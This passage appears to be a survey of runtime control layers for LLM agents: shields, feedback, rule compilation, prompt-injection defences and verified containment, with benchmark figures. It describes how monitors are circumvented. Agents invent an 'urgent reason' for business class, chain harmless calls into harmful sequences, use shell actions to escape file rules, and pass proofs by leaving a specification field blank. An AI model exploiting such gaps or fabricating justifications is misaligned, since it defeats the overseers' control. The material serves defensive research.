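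Redrawing can also take too long. In one example from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), only 2 of 500 outputs from a Llama model satisfied the required grammar, which implies about 250 draws per valid output. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) limits the number of attempts. Its system generates calls under a grammar if it has access to the model's token probabilities, prompts the model again if it does not, and returns an error call when the attempts run out. If a mask enforces the format and redrawing enforces the policy, the accepted calls follow the masked distribution renormalised over the allowed calls, which generally differs from the original model's distribution renormalised over the same calls.

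Most deployed checks tell the agent what went wrong, and reading this changes the distribution of its next call. In the terms used earlier for shields, the new distribution is ρ, and it need not equal the renormalised policy.

The change may be an improvement. In the travel example, feedback preserves more of the trips the agent meant to make by air, much as projection picks a replacement close to the original action. Feedback can also keep an agent from getting stuck. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that when a shield only blocks calls, agents may keep attempting the blocked calls and never finish the task. Their shield adds advice, such as checking the distance before booking. It can give the advice as text or, with access to the token probabilities, mask unsafe calls and raise the probability of calls that make progress. Raising the probabilities of only some permitted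 calls changes the ratios among them, so this version differs from the renormalised policy even where a plain mask would match it.

Feedback also reveals information. Anand and colleagues saw unshielded agents invent an "urgent reason" to justify business class, and a message explaining that business class requires one could encourage this. The negotiation system in the next experiment leaves the buyer's price limit out of its rejection messages.

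### Blocking compared with recovery

In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what recovery adds to blocking. Their layer, OCL, sits between an agent and the transactions it proposes. In the test, a language model sold goods to 50 simulated buyers who tried to push the price too low, extract private data or waste time. Fixed rules covered the price range, the seller's role and private information. OCL projected any price below the seller's minimum onto the nearest permitted price by replacing it with the minimum, then checked the result.

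| Control | Runs with a violation | Deals without a violation | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Minimum price only | 42% | 50% | 3.3 |
| OCL, blocking only | 0% | 60% | 8.5 |
| OCL with replacement | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

Writing the rules into the prompt did not help at all. Blocking actions without replacing them was enough to prevent violations, but a third of the possible deals fell through and negotiations took almost three times as long.

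Shi and colleagues then compared OCL with ToolGuard, an earlier system that compiles company policies into code. With ToolGuard, the seller model could revise each rejected proposal once. Only 74 of the 120 revisions passed, compared with all 75 of OCL's automatic replacements. Yet ToolGuard ended with violation-free deals in 92% of runs and OCL in 88%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A failed revision does little harm when the negotiation continues and the model can try again. Automatic replacement also requires an obvious nearest permitted action, which exists for a price but not for an email.

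### Turning text into something a rule can check

A fixed rule cannot evaluate free text directly, so builders of these checks first reduce each call to a limited set of facts.

In *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a language model extracts individual rules from policy documents, translates them into temporal logic, splits vague ones and merges duplicates. The system groups the rules by action, so a proposal to delete data triggers only the rules about deletion. At run time, it establishes the facts each rule mentions by searching the agent's history, asking yes/no questions or calling content-moderation software. It then runs code to check the action against the rules.

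The final verdict is not strictly logical. Because some extracted rules may be wrong, each has a learned weight θ. The system compares two hypothetical cases, one where the agent takes the action and one where it does not, with

P(case) ∝ exp( sum of θ over the rules that hold in that case )

The action passes if P(act) − P(not act) is at least some tolerance ε. Suppose the action breaks one rule and leaving it out breaks none. If the rule has weight 2, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, and the difference is −0.76. If it has weight 0.5, the difference is −0.24. With ε = −0.5, the system blocks the action when the weight is 2 and allows it when the weight is 0.5.

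Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 recorded runs of web agents, many of them under attack. It classified 90% to 92% of the runs correctly and wrongly flagged 4% to 6% of the safe ones. When GPT-4o was asked about every rule in turn, it classified 82% correctly, wrongly flagged 15% to 18% of the safe runs, and took more than twice as long. ShieldAgent still took over 30 seconds per run.

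The results were weaker when ShieldAgent advised an agent while it worked. The share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 45% to 64%, averaged over six websites. More than a third still broke a rule, and the figures don't include how many tasks the agent completed. Finding a violation in a recorded run is evidently easier than getting an agent to finish the task without one.

#### Finite records and a solver

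*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The method converts each proposed tool call and its context into a record with a fixed set of fields, each with a few possible values. The fields include whether the user's task requires the tool, whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content, and whether an approval is pending.

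This makes the problem finite again, because the number of possible records is limited even though the number of possible emails may not be. Before deployment, a solver can search all the records for one that the rules allow but a safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, a language model revises the rules and the solver searches again. Administrators review the result. At run time, the system checks the record against the finished rules, blocks the call if the record breaks a rule, and adds the verdict to the agent's history.

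The table shows results on AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources. Each cell gives the percentage without ActGov, then with it.

| Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6 / 0.4 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 65.0 / 58.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6 / 0.4 | 65.0 / 61.7 | 62.5 / 54.6 |
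| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6 / 0.7 | 76.7 / 60.0 | 72.9 / 51.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1 / 0.7 | 46.7 / 43.3 | 41.4 / 34.3 |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, and on the older AgentDojo benchmark it stopped every one. How much it reduced task completion varied a lot between models. With DeepSeek, the attack success rate fell by 8 percentage points while completion under attack fell by 22, which is worthwhile only if a successful attack does much more harm than an unfinished task. Rival defences reduced completion more on AgentDyn, where no model completed any tasks with two of them.

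The rules developed on AgentDojo also did not transfer to AgentDyn, where the DeepSeek agent completed only 10% of the tasks, although no attacks succeeded. Engineers would therefore have to develop new rules for each new set of tools and watch for legitimate calls that the rules reject.

#### Rules that change after deployment

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) also uses records, with fields for the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. A typical rule refuses any action that sends confidential data to an external recipient. When feedback reveals mistakes, a language model proposes changes to the rules. A verifier rejects any set of rules in which an "allow" rule and a "refuse" rule could match the same record.

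A new rule takes effect only after enough evidence supports it. If s past cases agree with the rule and c contradict it, VEPA models the rule's error rate as

Beta(α₀ + c, β₀ + s)

where α₀ and β₀ describe the assumption before any evidence. The rule becomes active when a high quantile of this distribution is below a set limit. With α₀ = β₀ = 1, five supporting cases and no contradictions put the 95% quantile at 39%, and 20 supporting cases lower it to 13%.

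After ten rounds of feedback, active rules covered 80% to 89% of new events on three benchmarks. On the events they covered, VEPA had F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.76 on two of the benchmarks, compared with 0.79 and 0.67 for the best alternative. F1 penalises both missed violations and wrongful refusals, and a perfect classifier scores 1. In a test on a mixture of all three benchmarks, removing the verifier lowered F1 by 0.13, and letting new rules take effect immediately lowered it by 0.03. The tests used labelled records of agent behaviour, so they do not measure how many tasks an agent could finish under VEPA.

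The guarantees in both ActGov and VEPA apply only after the record has been created, and a language model fills in some of the record's fields. If the model labels an attacker's address as one the user supplied, the rules still give the verdict that follows from the record, but the record contains an error.

### Proving a property for every possible action

Listing all the actions is also unnecessary if a proof covers them. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the software that carries out an agent's actions, without making assumptions about the model. The proof treats the model as a procedure that may return any value of the right type, such as any file path for an action that reads a file.

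The proof has two parts. The first shows that each step of an abstract machine obeys the policy, whatever action the machine receives. The second shows that each step of the real software corresponds to a step of the abstract machine with the same action. By induction, the software obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies both parts.

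Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, with an interface that has four kinds of action. The verified software lets the agent read files only inside its workspace and call only tools on an approved list, and it limits the number of steps the agent can take. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each part in under three seconds.

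The proof does not use the policy's probabilities, so it holds even if an attacker controls the model. It also does not specify where the probability of rejected actions should go. The verified software blocks a rejected action by giving it no effect. Engineers can add redraws or feedback without weakening the guarantee, as long as every new call goes through the same software.

The guarantee covers only properties visible at the boundary between the agent and the outside world, such as which file it opens or which address it contacts, so it does not cover whether a message is truthful. It also requires every effect to pass through the verified interface. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", the agent can use it to read any file, and the proof about file reading guarantees little. Similarly, *AGATE* (2026) points out that a check may detect the call that starts a program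 but not what that program, or a remote service, does next.

A proof can also succeed because the property rules nothing out. In one of Moon and Varshney's tests, the standard template had no field for an effect that mattered in the workflow. When the language model writing the specification could see the source code, it left the nearest field blank. This made the safety condition true of every run, but it still passed all three automated quality checks.

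### Harm in meaning and in sequences

Critics object that much of the harm an agent can do comes from what its words mean, or from a series of calls that are each acceptable on their own. OCL's results support the point about meaning. Its fixed privacy rule looks for terms such as "password" and for long card numbers, and no violations remained when the scoring used the same rules. In a separate experiment, the sellers had deliberately weak instructions, and a language model judged the conversations against a broader policy that also covered promises to disclose data and payments outside the platform. With only the fixed rules in place, 57% of the attacks led to a violation.

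Shi and colleagues respond by learning rules about meaning from failures. Their system proposed 26 kinds of rule, and three passed tests for preventing violations without blocking safe steps. Those three reduced the share of attacks that caused a violation from 57% to 31%, with no false blocks in ordinary conversations. Using a rule of every kind reduced it only slightly further, to 29%, and caused false blocks in 13% of ordinary conversations. Even the three that passed blocked some safe steps in conversations with attackers.

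Other failures come from how the policy is written or compiled. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles policies into checks on tool calls and reports two attacks that a Llama agent carried out in travel tasks despite these checks. One added a calendar event, which the checks allowed because the compiled rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from. The other emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the policy did not forbid.

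Any check that considers each call alone can miss harm that comes from a sequence of calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a study in which attacks built from individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90% of the time. For example, an agent could query a list of patients and a medication database separately, then combine the answers into information it should not reveal.

The reply here is stronger because the state being checked can include the history. *ToolGuardian* (2026) permits a database query and an update to a GitHub project individually but denies the update when it would carry the database's records outside. OCL learned a rule against ordering a product that is already on its way, which stopped duplicates in all 12 risky cases and allowed all 12 normal orders. MENTOR tracks what the agent has done and still has to do, and passes a call only if the task can still end in compliance.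 This is the full check from the induction argument, applied to a manual for booking travel. These systems still need a person to write, or a model to learn, the rule that makes the sequence a violation.

Some violations cannot be detected from the history of a single run. Suppose a company forbids its agent to use health records when setting prices. Quotes of £80 and £120 are each acceptable, but if two customers who differ only in their health records get different quotes, comparing the two runs reveals a violation that neither shows alone. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that, for one class of such violations, a monitor that checks runs individually and never flags a compliant run will detect none of them. Nine language models approved almost every step of the paper's example when given the steps one at a time, but flagged the violation when given both runs together.
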